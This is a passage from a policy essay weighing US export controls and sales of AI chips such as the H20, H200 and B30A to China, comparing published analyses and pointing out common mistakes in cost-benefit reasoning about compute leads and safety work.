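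Washington has traded away controls before, though not for limits on AI. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* describes how, in the 2025 truce, the US eased restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in exchange for China easing its restrictions on rare earths. The commerce secretary also linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to China to a deal on rare earth magnets, according to Newsday. Beijing therefore has reason to believe that Washington will bargain over chips, but it has also learned that it can get relief by offering only minerals.

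The forum post *alesziegler's quick takes* proposes easing the controls to build trust before an immediate international pause. China's refusal of the H20 chip is a reason to doubt that easing them unconditionally would build trust.

### How published analyses rank the options

| Analysis | Ranking | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Prefers relief for chips that others can verify, then equipment controls; unsure whether chip controls help | A deal would be much safer than a race |
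| CNAS | Wants both kinds of control, with equipment controls as the source of lasting leverage | A longer American lead is good in itself |
| IFP | No chip exports preserve the largest advantage | Chinese companies would buy many of the chips |
| ITIF | H200 sales carry little risk | China can compete without them |

Marsh ranks the options by how they affect the chance of catastrophe, while the others mainly consider American advantage. He thinks chip controls would help in a race that ends soon. But they encourage China to make its own chips, and they encourage smuggling, which leaves hidden chips that make a later deal harder to verify. Equipment controls delay Chinese production, though he worries that they could eventually strengthen Chinese toolmakers enough to outweigh the delay. He has low confidence in the ranking and doesn't estimate how much lead the controls would add or what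 share of it would be spent on safety.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, by Adamson, Khan and colleagues, estimates that the United States would get 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 with a complete ban and no smuggling, but less than four times as much if it allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. That is a strong argument against the sales for someone who cares about the compute lead. Judging the danger also requires knowing what American developers would do with that lead.

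### Mistakes that change the answer

It is easy to count the same months twice. If developers spend three months of a six-month gain on safety, only three months remain to protect against Chinese domination. Adding six months of protection to three months of safety work would count nine months when the control gained only six. Similarly, estimates for a complete ban often assume no smuggling, so adding a gain from catching smugglers to such an estimate would count that gain twice.

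A single percentage also hides differences between dangers. Suppose the 1 point of added risk in the example is a risk of war, and the reader thinks war is half as bad as losing control of AI. The added risk then counts as 0.5 points, which lowers the break-even share to 8 per cent. Domination needs its own entry because protection against it doesn't depend on safety work. If the control also cut the chance of Chinese domination by 2 points, and the reader thought domination half as bad as losing control, the control would break even without any safety work. A higher chance of American domination would count against the control.

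Many of the numbers come from parties with a stake in the policy. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is 5 to 17 months more than today's. A control that added that much would break even at between 6 and 21 per cent. Nvidia, which said in 2025 that the controls would cost it $5.5 billion, warns that they push other countries towards Chinese AI. The US government also has a financial stake, because it planned to take 25 per cent of the proceeds from H200 sales, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Repeating the calculation with the other side's figures is one safeguard. If a control still looks good with Nvidia's estimate of the harm, the case for it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

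Finally, a control is easier to impose than to undo. After the US lifted its ban on selling the H20 chip to China, the Chinese government discouraged purchases. Chinese factories and toolmakers that grew because of a control will also outlast it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes racing as accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits. A control can have the same fault if it gives the US a two-year lead but helps create a Chinese industry that lasts twenty years.

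Sales are hard to undo as well. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the US could later restore controls on the H200 but could not recover chips already in China. Those chips would lose most of their value within a few years, so a mistaken sale probably does less lasting damage than a control that creates a permanent competitor. This is less reassuring to anyone who expects AI to become dangerous within those few years.
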